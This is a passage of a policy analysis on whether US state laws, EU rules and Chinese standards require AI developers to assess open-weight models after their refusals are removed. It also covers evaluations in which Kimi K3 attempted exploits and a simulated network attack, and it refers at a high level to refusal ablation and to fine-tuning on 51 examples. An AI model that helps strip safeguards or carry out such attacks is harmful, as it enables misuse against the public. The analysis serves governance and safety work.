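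The US institute, CAISI, has also tested Chinese open-weight models. It evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in November 2025, on cyber, software engineering, science and mathematics. NIST reports that the model improved only modestly on DeepSeek V3.1, which CAISI had tested earlier. These findings compare the models' abilities but don't measure how much an attacker could add by training one of them further.

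The two institutes jointly assessed Moonshot's next major model, Kimi K3. CAISI (2026) published their preliminary assessment on 23 July, a week after Moonshot launched the model. Moonshot planned to release the weights by 27 July. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) or to attack the simulated network. The institutes do not report removing those safeguards. They did switch off the system-level safeguards on the US closed models in the comparison, to reduce refusals and measure the models' maximum abilities.

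| Model | Safeguards during the tests | Average progress through the 32-step network attack | Exploit-writing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Largely no obstacle; no removal described | Step 11 | Score of 24% |
| Kimi K3 | Did not prevent attempts; no removal described | Step 17 | Score of 32%; full control of the target in 0 of 41 tasks |
| Most cyber-capable US closed models | System-level safeguards switched off | Step 28.5 | Full control in 20 of 41 tasks on average |

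The different treatment makes sense for comparing ability, because a closed model's filters would have lowered its score, while Kimi K3 attempted the tasks anyway. But switching off system-level safeguards leaves any refusal training in the weights, so it is not the same as using a helpful-only model. It also does not show what hostile fine-tuning could add to a closed or an open-weight model.

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven out of ten for the two best closed models in earlier tests. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. CAISI also notes that the network had no active defenders, did not penalize setting off alarms and was deliberately built with a route for the attacker. The result supports only the conclusion that the model can attack small, poorly defended business networks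 by itself if somebody directs it to and gives it a way in.

TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence. Anyone could then alter the model, and the scores applied only to the original version. UK AISI had planned to test Kimi K3 after the weights came out, but on the same basis as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, without special elicitation.

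None of these tests meets the standard that UK AISI recommended to developers in August 2025. The institutes' approach is reasonable, since they wanted quick and comparable measurements, and testers have little reason to remove refusals from a model that already complies. An attacker with the weights can do at least as much as the unaltered model, so the results are best treated as a minimum. If the unaltered model fails to carry out an attack, a developer still has to find out whether a fine-tuned version would succeed. In the narrower field of protein models, UK AISI found in October 2026 that data filtering in open-weight models did not necessarily survive fine-tuning.

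### International statements

The *International AI Safety Report* has wider backing, but it doesn't oblige developers to test for the removal of safeguards either. Its second key update (2025) warned that fine-tuning easily reverses defences against tampering. A disclaimer describes the update as a synthesis of research that doesn't necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. A regulator could still cite the update or the 2026 edition to show that developers can foresee users removing safeguards.

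At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which required them to publish policies on managing severe risks, and four more joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). When METR first compared the published policies in August 2024, all of them used capability thresholds, the approach that GovAI recommended to NIST. If a model crosses such a threshold, a company that plans to publish the weights still has to decide how much to rely on its safeguards.

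By December 2025, twelve companies had published policies of this kind. METR's list includes Meta and OpenAI, which have both released open-weight models, but not Alibaba, DeepSeek or Moonshot.

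## Who answers for a model that someone else has altered

A developer may publish a model that refuses dangerous requests, and someone else may then post a copy that answers them. A law on risk assessment can make either party responsible for assessing the altered copy. Who is responsible depends largely on whether the change was a foreseeable modification, meaning a third-party change that the original developer could expect when it released the model. Removing refusals clearly qualifies, since people routinely do it to open-weight models.

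Other changes are harder to classify. The developer of a model can expect some biology start-up to retrain it on private laboratory data, but can't know what the data contain or how much the model will learn from them.

### Two ways to assign the duty

A law can make the first developer assess foreseeable modifications before release. That developer usually has the most money and expertise, and it can still decide to keep the weights private. But it then has to account for the choices of people it doesn't know and can't control.

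A law can instead pass duties to whoever alters the model. This suits a company that retrains a model and sells the result under its own name, because the company knows what it changed and regulators can find it. The approach works much less well when an anonymous person removes a model's refusals and posts the copy. That person is unlikely to file a risk assessment, and other people will have downloaded the copy by the time a regulator identifies who posted it.

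Developers also try to control later users through licences that forbid certain uses. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, consider such terms hard to enforce and point to the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit ban in the licence.

A law could require a model's first developer to assess the risks of altered copies in advance, and still hold the person who altered a copy liable for the damage it does.

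### California's SB 1047

The clearest example of a duty on the first developer is California's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which the legislature passed in August 2024 but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. The bill would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. It would also have covered their "derivatives", which included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and, up to a limit, copies that someone had changed after training.

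SB 1047 defined a "post-training modification" as any change to a model's capabilities, and its examples included "removing safeguards against hazardous misuse or misbehavior of the model". Binding duties depended on this definition, whereas the EU AI Act mentions the removal of guardrails only in a recital.

Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol with a testing procedure. The procedure had to evaluate, with reasonable care, whether the model or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The protocol also had to describe in detail "how the testing procedure assesses the risks associated with post-training modifications". Those modifications included removing safeguards, so a developer could not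 have complied by testing only the model with its safeguards intact.

The developer would then have had to take reasonable care to implement safeguards to prevent the model and its derivatives from causing critical harm. The developer could not have released the model if there was an unreasonable risk that it or a derivative would cause or materially enable such harm. Critics said this amounted to a ban on open weights.

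Some of the bill's duties covered only the copies of a model that its developer controlled. The developer had to be able to shut those copies down and had to report safety incidents that affected them, but it did not have to recall copies on other people's computers. The duty to test derivatives and the ban on unreasonably risky releases were not limited to copies the developer controlled.

The bill still left developers some discretion. The testing procedure had to take safeguards into account "as appropriate", so a developer could have counted durable ones, such as effective filtering of the training data. The bill did not specify whether to test a helpful-only model or one after hostile fine-tuning, but it required developers to consider applicable guidance from the U.S. AI Safety Institute. If the institute had finalised its July 2024 draft, a developer in California would have been legally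 required to consider advice that assumed the attacker had the weights.

### Where SB 1047 moved responsibility

Under SB 1047, a person who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, created a new covered model and became its developer. Below that threshold, the person who made the change did not take on a developer's duties. An earlier amendment, reproduced in the blogger thezvi's *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, set the threshold at 25% of the computing power used to train the original model.

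The bill's final wording appears to contain a drafting error. A fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost *more* than $10 million. Read literally, this excluded nearly every copy fine-tuned to stop refusing, because that kind of fine-tuning costs so little. A copy altered by refusal ablation, which edits the weights without further training, would arguably still have counted, because the bill separately included modifications "unrelated to fine-tuning". Two copies with the same abilities and the same lack of refusals could therefore have had different legal status.

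The legislature almost certainly did not intend this. The error also matters less than it first appears, because the duty to describe how testing assesses post-training modifications set no minimum cost for those modifications. A developer would still have had to consider cheap fine-tuning in its tests, although it could have disputed whether the ban on risky releases covered the resulting copies.

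### What California enacted instead

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to propose a policy for the most advanced models, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. The law relies mainly on requiring developers to publish information. Unlike the vetoed bill, it does not ban releases that pose an unreasonable risk or define a derivative.

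*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's unofficial copy of the law, requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a framework that describes how they assess "whether a frontier model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk", apply mitigations, and review both before deployment. When they deploy a new model, they must also publish summaries of their "assessments of catastrophic risks from the frontier model" and the results. Neither provision mentions changes by other people or the removal of safeguards.

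SB 53 can still reasonably be read as requiring a developer to consider such changes. It defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that the developer's activities, including deployment, will materially contribute to mass harm. An open-weight developer therefore deploys its model partly so that others can modify it, and can foresee that some of them will remove the refusals. The framework also covers the model's capabilities, which refusal training leaves in place, before it covers mitigations.

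However, SB 53 only requires the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" these matters. A developer could describe an approach that tests the model as shipped, follow it exactly and publish the results. The strongest legal objection would rest on SB 53's separate ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If an open-weight developer reported a low risk without disclosing that the result depended on refusals anyone could remove, the attorney general might argue that the report was misleading. The developer could invoke SB 53's defence for statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.

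A person who removes a model's refusals will rarely have duties of their own under California's SB 53, because the law applies to developers that have used, or intend to use, more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that this total includes later fine-tuning as well as the first training run. The law is less clear about whether a company that fine-tunes someone else's model must count the first developer's operations as its own. Its definition of a developer refers to computing power that "the person has used", which suggests that the company need not count them.

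By contrast, a company that already trains frontier models must publish a report before deploying "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", and the provision doesn't require the existing model to be its own. If such a company removed the refusals from a rival's open-weight model and released it, it would have to decide whether the change was substantial. The effect on risk would suggest that it was, even though the change takes little computing.

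The size threshold also excludes many open-weight models. The largest Llama-3 model used about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, well below the threshold. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* estimates that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations now, but cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

### New York removed an explicit reference to modification

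New York's RAISE Act began with a provision much closer to SB 1047. The New York State Senate text of the bill as introduced required developers to describe how their testing assessed whether a model could be "misused, modified, combined with other software" or used to create another model in a way that would produce critical risk. A Senate text from a different stage of the bill kept the reference to modification and added the possibility that someone might run the model with more computing power. Neither text mentioned removing safeguards, but removing a model's refusals is plainly a way of modifying it.

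The introduced version also covered harm by an "intervening human actor". The developer would be responsible for such harm only if its activities had made it "substantially easier or more likely" for that person to inflict it. This would have been a sensible way to handle altered copies. The developer would not escape responsibility just because someone else had removed the refusals and built a weapon, but it would have a defence if its model had made little difference.

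Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She had already agreed changes with the legislature, and she signed them in March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments bring the act into line with California's law and take effect on 1 January 2027.

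The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's definitions of "deploy" and "catastrophic risk" and most of its publication duties. Its framework requirements omit the clause on testing for modification. The case for an implied duty is therefore the same as in California, except that a court might conclude that the legislature meant to drop the requirement, since the earlier text named modification and the amended text does not. The better explanation may be that New York adopted California's wording because it wanted the same rules.

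New York's wording is slightly more demanding in one respect, because developers must describe "in detail" how they "handle" each matter. If an open-weight developer described in detail how it handles mitigations, it would be odd to leave out how easily people can remove them. The state's Department of Financial Services can also make rules under the act, and could perhaps use that power to ask about altered copies.

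The amended act also preserves a developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for harm. An open-weight developer could use this provision to blame whoever removed the refusals. But the provision concerns responsibility for harm, so it would not excuse a developer that failed to publish its risk assessments or follow its own framework. For those failures, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Under SB 1047, the penalty for a first violation that caused harm could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or $10 million if that computing cost $100 million.

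### Illinois added audits

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the third state with such a law (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Latham & Watkins writes in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) that the act "largely tracks" the laws in California and New York.

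LegiScan's bill summary, *IL SB0315* (2026), says large developers must publish a framework "addressing catastrophic-risk assessment, mitigations, cybersecurity, internal governance" and other matters. They must also publish reports summarizing their risk assessments before they deploy new or "substantially modified" models. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* adds that these summaries must be machine-readable. Because the act closely follows California's, any duty to assess changes made by other people is probably implied here too.

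The main difference is that large developers must hire an independent auditor every year, from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither of the other states requires this. The auditor checks compliance with the act's framework requirements. An auditor should therefore notice if a developer skips a test without refusals that its framework includes, but has much less basis for objecting if the framework never mentions such a test.

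| Text | Status | What the developer must assess or publish | Modification by others | Removal of safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed in 2024 | Assess whether the model and its derivatives pose an unreasonable risk | Named | Named |
| SB 53 (California) | Enacted in 2025 | Publish a framework and summaries of risk assessments | Implied | Implied |
| RAISE Act (New York), as introduced | Superseded | Describe how testing assesses whether the model could be modified dangerously | Named | Implied |
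| RAISE Act, as amended | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish a detailed framework and summaries of risk assessments | Implied | Implied |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Signed in 2026 | Publish a framework and summaries of risk assessments; hire an auditor | Probably implied | Probably implied |

### When a modifier becomes a provider in the EU

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 make the person who modifies a model responsible for it, but only when the change is very large. Anyone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than one third of the computing power used to train the original. A company that modifies a model with systemic risk to this extent may then have to evaluate the new model and mitigate its risks.

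The Commission's limit and the one in the earlier SB 1047 amendment rise as the original model grows, while the final version of SB 1047 used a fixed number of operations. The table shows, for two original models, how much computing a modifier would have to use before taking on duties. The figures for SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act are based on the assumption that only the modifier's own computing counts.

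| Rule | Original trained with 10²⁶ operations | Original trained with 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier SB 1047 amendment (25% of original) | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁶ |
| SB 1047 as passed (fixed, and above $10 million) | 3 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| European Commission guidelines (one third of original) | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁶ |
| SB 53 and amended RAISE Act (fixed) | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |

For the larger model, SB 1047 would have moved responsibility to someone who used only 3% as much computing power as the first developer, which is still far more than anyone needs to remove refusals.

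### How far refusal removal falls below the limit

Take the largest Llama-3 model, with 405 billion weights and about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations of training. One third of that is 1.2 × 10²⁵. Dombrowski and colleagues removed most of the model's refusals by fine-tuning it on 51 examples. Suppose that each example is 1,000 tokens long and that the model goes through the whole set ten times, which makes 510,000 tokens. These two figures are assumptions, but the result would hardly change if they were wrong by a factor of 100. Using the same rule of six operations per weight for each token:

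6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (5.1 × 10⁵) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁸

This is about one ten-millionth of the Commission's limit. To reach it, the person would have to fine-tune the model on about five trillion tokens, and refusal ablation would involve no training.

Hostile fine-tuning could also stay below the limit. If the computing used to train the original model cost $100 million, reaching the one-third limit would cost about $33 million at the same prices. OpenAI's hypothetical attacker, with millions of dollars to spend, could add new skills to such a model without becoming a provider.

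The amount of computing used to modify a model roughly indicates how much work was involved, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous the result is. Lowering the limit wouldn't solve this, because a limit low enough to cover the removal of refusals would also cover a hospital that fine-tunes a model on its medical notes, and probably most hobbyists. Lawmakers could instead place duties on anyone who deliberately removes safeguards and distributes the result. This would target the relevant conduct more closely, but would still be hard to enforce against anonymous people.

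### Whether the duty returns to the first developer

Apart from a drafting error, SB 1047 was fairly clear about who would answer for an altered model. The first developer would have had to assess what others might do to its model, and would have remained responsible for altered copies until someone made a change large and expensive enough to make them a developer also.

In the EU, the first provider keeps its duties under the AI Act when someone else's modification falls below the one-third limit, which determines whether a modification creates a second provider. For a model with systemic risk, these duties include assessing the sources of that risk under Article 55. The objection that the altered copy is someone else's work is weak when the change is as predictable as the removal of refusals.

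The objection is stronger for changes that the original provider can't reproduce. Suppose a start-up retrains a model on private biology data, using less than a third of the compute that trained the original. The start-up does not become a provider, and the original provider can't test the result without the data. The original provider can assess the risk of such retraining in general, for example by fine-tuning the model on the best biology data it can obtain, but nobody has a duty as a provider to evaluate the actual altered model. For models without systemic risk, even the original provider has no duty to evaluate dangerous abilities.

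The American state laws don't clearly make anyone responsible for altered models. They don't cover most people who alter a model, and the original developer largely decides whether its framework covers altered copies. California and New York both require large developers to comply with their own frameworks, so one that commits to testing its model without refusals must do so. This gives cautious lawyers a reason to leave the test out of the framework.

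## Misuse of open-source models in China's AI safety governance frameworks

Chinese companies publish many of the most capable open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. In September 2025, China's main AI standards committee warned that criminals could train harmful versions of such models, but it did not clearly ask developers to test a model after removing its safeguards. The tests Chinese companies face before opening an AI service to the public measure it with its safeguards working.

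Official Chinese texts usually use the term "open-source" models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, traces the government's phrase "open source and openness" to a 2017 AI plan. He notes that the phrase now refers to open weights but has a broader meaning.

### Who issues the texts and what force they have

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. It oversees National Technical Committee 260 (TC260), which writes many of China's technical standards for AI, and CNCERT-CC, the national computer emergency response centre.

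TC260 published the AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 on 9 September 2024 (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #17*). *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework* (Mark, 2024) describes it as "non-binding yet helpful guidance" for developers, service providers and users. TC260 and CNCERT-CC released Framework 2.0 a year later. It is also non-binding, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), although its contributors included influential government-linked technical bodies as well as Alibaba and Huawei.

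The binding rules are in the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and other agencies issued in 2023. Özcan and colleagues note that the measures apply to both open and closed models but focus on content control, intellectual property and users' rights. The measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, so a company that builds a public chatbot on an open-weight model has to follow them, while somebody who runs the same model privately does not.

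National standards fall somewhere between guidance and law. Standards with the prefix "GB" are mandatory, while those with "GB/T" are only recommended. The standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, is a recommended one, but in practice it has more force because companies use its tests for the security assessment that the Interim Measures require of services able to influence public opinion.

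| Text | Who wrote or issued it | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures (2023) | CAC and other agencies | Binding on services offered to the public |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | TC260 | Recommended, but companies rely on it for a mandatory assessment |
| Framework 1.0 (2024) | TC260 | Non-binding |
| Framework 2.0 (2025) | TC260 and CNCERT-CC | Non-binding |

Guidance can turn into standards quickly. Four months after Framework 1.0, TC260 drafted a list of the standards needed to implement it, and some of those, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force by October 2025. Sheehan and Singer expect China to do this much faster than the United States does with NIST's guidance. A framework's guidance on open models could therefore become a test that companies have to pass.

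### The risks Framework 2.0 names

Framework 2.0 is partly a response to open models. China Daily (2025) reports that its preface describes recent breakthroughs as "beyond expectation" and includes among them the open release of small, efficient models, which made AI systems much easier to deploy.

Sheehan and Singer call the framework the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. One of those risks is that a defect in a published model spreads to everything built on it. If a base model tends to write insecure code, for example, hundreds of companies that fine-tune it may ship products with the same weakness without knowing where it came from.

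The framework also warns that open-source foundation models make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'". This describes misuse by someone who alters the weights, the danger that hostile fine-tuning is meant to measure. California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act don't mention this danger.

In a separate passage on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles, the framework warns that extremists could obtain dangerous knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents and gives them to the model along with the question. As a countermeasure, it proposes keeping sensitive data from these fields out of the training material.

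Filtering of this kind survives fine-tuning better than refusal training does, but the framework's own warning about retrieval points to its main weakness.

### Whether Framework 2.0 asks for testing after removal

Sheehan and Singer found only one technical countermeasure for the risks of open models themselves, and they consider it unsatisfying. It calls for stronger assessment of "security flaws propagation" from foundation models and open-source models. They report no request to test models with their safeguards removed.

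Propagation of flaws is a different problem from removal of safeguards. A flaw propagates when the original developer makes a mistake and later users inherit it. When someone trains away a model's refusals, the original model may have worked as intended, and the later user introduces the problem on purpose. A developer could therefore check thoroughly whether its model's bugs survive fine-tuning without checking whether its refusals do.

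The countermeasure could also be read more broadly to cover removable refusals. Refusals that anyone can remove with 51 examples are arguably a security flaw, and every downloaded copy has it. A developer who read the countermeasure this way would try to remove the model's refusals by fine-tuning and report the result. The warning about malicious models gives this reading some support, since it is hard to assess that risk without trying to make one. But the quoted countermeasure doesn't ask for such a test, though the drafters could have added it in a few words.

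It also doesn't name the party that should do the assessing, which could be the developer, the platform that hosts the weights or a government tester. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by a European project that follows Chinese standards, reports that Framework 1.0 gave separate advice to each group involved with AI, while Framework 2.0 arranges its advice by stages in a system's life. The newer arrangement works well for a company that builds and runs one system, but it makes responsibility for assessing an open-weight model harder to settle, because the model passes to strangers partway through its life and advice about a stage doesn't by itself identify who should follow it.

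Framework 2.0 also introduced five risk levels, from low to extremely serious. The level depends on how intelligent the system is, where people use it and on what scale, but not on whether its weights are public. A developer about to publish weights can only guess where and how widely people will use the model, because a hospital's assistant and a criminal's altered copy may both come from the same file. The hospital might well grade its own system, but no one can expect a criminal to do so.

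Ten days after the release, TC260 began recruiting organisations to turn the scale into a formal standard. The drafters of that standard could still add the availability of model weights as a factor, or treat the worst foreseeable use as the relevant use.

### How the standard for AI services tests refusals

GB/T 45654-2025 took effect in November 2025. It grew out of TC260-003, a technical document that the committee issued in February 2024, and it keeps the same basic design. A provider prepares banks of test questions, draws a random sample from each, and checks how the service responds. These are the minimum figures in the 2024 document:

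| Questions | Size of the bank | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions covering 31 listed risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The 31 risks range from banned political content to discrimination and leaked trade secrets. The last row includes harmless questions about topics such as Chinese history and culture, so that a provider can't pass by making its model refuse everything. A service could answer up to 15 of the 300 questions it should refuse and still pass.

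These are refusal rates and content checks on a working service, and the standard uses them for a reasonable purpose. Sheehan and Singer observe that control over politically sensitive content has driven most of China's binding AI rules so far. Testing a chatbot's responses is a sensible way for a regulator to find out what the chatbot will tell the Chinese public.

### Why a model can pass and still be dangerous once altered

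Suppose an open-weight model refuses all 300 of the questions it should refuse, where the pass mark is 285, and its developer then publishes the weights. Dombrowski and colleagues used refusal ablation to alter a Llama model, which then complied with 98% of dangerous biology questions. If the method worked as well on this model, the altered copy would refuse about six of the 300 questions.

The original service would still pass because it hasn't changed. The altered copy would fail badly, but nobody has to test it unless someone offers it to the public in China. The assessment doesn't cover a person who uses the copy on a private machine or in another country.

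A perfect score also doesn't measure the model's knowledge, which the provider would have to test separately.

China has safeguards outside the model that most countries lack. Webster points out that people in China must pass several layers of identity checks to get online and to reach large audiences, and that the authorities watch the main platforms closely. He thinks officials are probably right to be confident that they could trace a dissident who used an altered model to organise people. Those controls are much less effective against someone who asks an altered model for help with a pathogen and never posts the answer, and they do not apply to the many people who download Chinese models abroad.

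### The framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI

Chinese researchers have gone further than the standards committee in separating what a model can do from how it behaves. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI published the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. The framework is a research text that developers may adopt voluntarily, though the laboratory's links to the state may give it some influence with officials.

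The framework uses red lines for unacceptable risks and yellow lines as early warnings. A model below the yellow line can go into ordinary use with monitoring. A model between the two lines needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If a model crosses the red line, its developer should stop developing or deploying it. To decide where a model falls, the assessor looks at the ability that would make harm possible, the people or systems that might cause the harm, and the environment in which the model runs.

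Publishing the weights changes that environment completely and is hard to reconcile with "controlled deployment". A developer that followed the framework closely and found its model between the yellow and red lines would have good reason to keep the weights private, at least until it could show that the model stayed below the yellow line with its refusals removed.

Developers already face this problem. When the laboratory's researchers first applied the framework to recent models, they found that none had crossed a red line, but they could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks.

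Concordia AI addressed open release much more directly in the 2026 framework it wrote with Z.AI. In it, Tse and colleagues say that assessments of open-weight models should take hostile fine-tuning into account. Of the Chinese texts, this framework comes closest to recommending that models be assessed with their safeguards removed, but it is voluntary.

Concordia AI also runs a platform that monitors the risks of leading models. According to headlines in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, safeguards against misuse were improving in early 2026, but Concordia AI's risk indices rose severalfold by August as several models crossed a key threshold. Better safeguards on an open-weight model offset its greater ability only while people leave them in place.

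### Official steps in 2026

A revision of China's Cybersecurity Law that mentions AI took effect in January 2026. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* describes it mainly as a signal of the government's priorities, with no new binding obligations for developers. The revision continues China's practice of adding AI provisions to existing laws instead of passing a single AI law.

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that TC260 then set up a working group on AI safety and that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-backed institution that tests AI systems, expanded its safety benchmark to cover frontier risks, meaning the severe risks of the most advanced models. The working group could speed up the writing of standards. The government benchmark would be a natural place to test models with their safeguards removed, but it may cover dangerous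 subjects without doing so. If it counts a refusal as a safe answer, then, like the service standard, it doesn't measure what a model can do once its refusals are removed.

On July 16, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that overtook Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a popular coding leaderboard within a day. The clearest political signal came on July 17, when President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). Webster points out that Xi also used the speech to call for stronger awareness of risk and better measures against loss of control.

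By 10 September, China's AI regulator had flagged two specific dangers, loss of control and the combination of AI with biology. TC260 then issued a third version of its framework, which Concordia AI covered on 23 September. Framework 2.0 is therefore no longer current. Its omissions are evidence of official thinking in 2025, but they don't establish what developers are asked to do under version 3.0.

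In October, the newsletter covered new Chinese export controls on AI, which its headline described as "not the end of open weight".

### Growing concern, or promotion without a removal test

Chinese officials may be growing steadily more worried about misuse. Framework 2.0 gave far more attention to open models and weapons than its predecessor did. China's arms control white paper warned about AI and chemicals that have both civilian and military uses, but left out other ways of misusing AI. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a state-affiliated think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Academics are also studying misuse. In March 2026, Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy published a collection of papers on how terrorists and criminal groups might misuse AI, with proposals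 for domestic measures and cooperation with the United States.

On the other reading, Beijing is promoting open models and accepts the risk. As Webster notes, the government could stop a Chinese company from publishing weights, so it presumably did not find the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 unacceptable, even though US and UK government testers reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Open releases have considerable benefits. They put Chinese technology into products around the world, attract investors and staff to young companies, and suit companies that have too few advanced chips to serve every customer themselves.

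Webster sees a tension between development and security, which Chinese law treats as equally important, and he thinks officials have not yet decided how to balance them. He rejects the idea that Xi simply endorsed open weights. His account seems right about what officials say, but their actions so far lean towards openness, because the releases continue and neither Framework 2.0 nor the service standard includes a removal test.

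Webster suggests this might change if a cyberattack using a Chinese model damaged important Chinese systems or the country's reputation. It might also change if a demonstration showed that AI had helped someone design a new pathogen, even if the demonstration took place safely in a laboratory. He gives less weight to benchmark scores alone, since an attacker also needs skill, computing power and a motive.

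Officials may also feel they have time. Silicon Valley usually estimates that the best open Chinese models are about six months behind the leading American ones. Chinese experts told Webster that the Americans would therefore probably run into any new danger first. Beijing could then block the next open release. This plan is reasonable for dangers that become public, but American companies may not disclose what they learn. The plan also protects only against models that haven't been released yet.

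Companies might stop publishing model weights without being told to. Alibaba offered the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 only through its own service, which Webster attributes to the company's large cloud business, but went back to publishing weights with Qwen 3.8. Commercial decisions like these can remove a risk for a few months and then bring it back with the next model.

If the government becomes more worried, Webster expects it might demand better safeguards before it considers a ban on open releases. His examples are leaving key information out of the training data and training models to refuse. These two measures are far from equal for published weights. A regulator that accepted refusal training would have to test an altered copy of the model to find out whether the training had reduced the risk at all.

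## Whether closed-model assessments must assume stolen weights

A thief who has a closed model's weights can remove its safeguards as easily as someone who downloads an open-weight model. A risk assessment for a closed model can ignore theft, estimate its probability, or assume it has happened. NIST's draft guidance and the EU Code both call for something close to an estimate, and neither calls for assuming theft. But a developer can't make a proper estimate unless it knows what the model could do without its safeguards.

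### The same theft counted three ways

Suppose a closed model causes an expected $1 million of harm a year through its service, with every safeguard working. A thief who ran it without safeguards would add an expected $100 million of harm a year, and the chance of theft is 2% a year. These numbers are invented.

| Treatment of theft | Calculation | Expected harm in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | $1 million | $1 million |
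| Estimate its probability | $1 million + 2% × $100 million | $3 million |
| Assume it has happened | $1 million + $100 million | $101 million |

Whether the developer's limit is $5 million or $2 million, the model passes only if the developer does not assume theft.

A developer needs the $100 million figure only if it estimates the chance of theft or assumes theft will happen. The only good way to get the figure is to test the model with its refusals removed, and perhaps after hostile fine-tuning as well. A rule that asks for an estimate therefore leads the developer to assess the model without its safeguards, even though the model stays closed. The developer can then discount the result to account for its security, which it couldn't do if it had to assume theft.

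The estimate also gives the security team a target. If *T* is the limit, *G* the harm through the guarded service and *U* the harm from a stolen copy, the yearly chance of theft *p* must satisfy:

*p* ≤ (*T* − *G*) / *U*

With a limit of $5 million, *p* can be at most 4%. If theft of the next model would do ten times as much harm, the maximum falls to 0.4%. Security that was good enough for one model may therefore be too weak for its successor.

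A one-year estimate leaves out the fact that a thief keeps the weights. Suppose that theft can happen only at the start of a year, that a stolen copy stays equally dangerous, and that a second theft adds nothing. Over five years, the expected harm from theft is:

$100 million × Σ (1 − 0.98ᵗ), for *t* = 1 to 5 ≈ $29 million

The true figure is nearly three times the $10 million you would get by adding up five separate 2% risks, because an early theft does harm in every later year. It is still far below the $500 million you would get by assuming theft at the start.

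The expected harm also depends on who steals the weights. The 2% chance of theft might consist of a 1.5% chance that a state steals the weights and keeps them secret, causing $20 million of expected harm a year, and a 0.5% chance that criminals steal them, causing $340 million. The state is three times as likely to succeed, but the criminals account for $1.7 million of the $2 million in expected harm from theft.

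### What NIST's Objective 3 asks for

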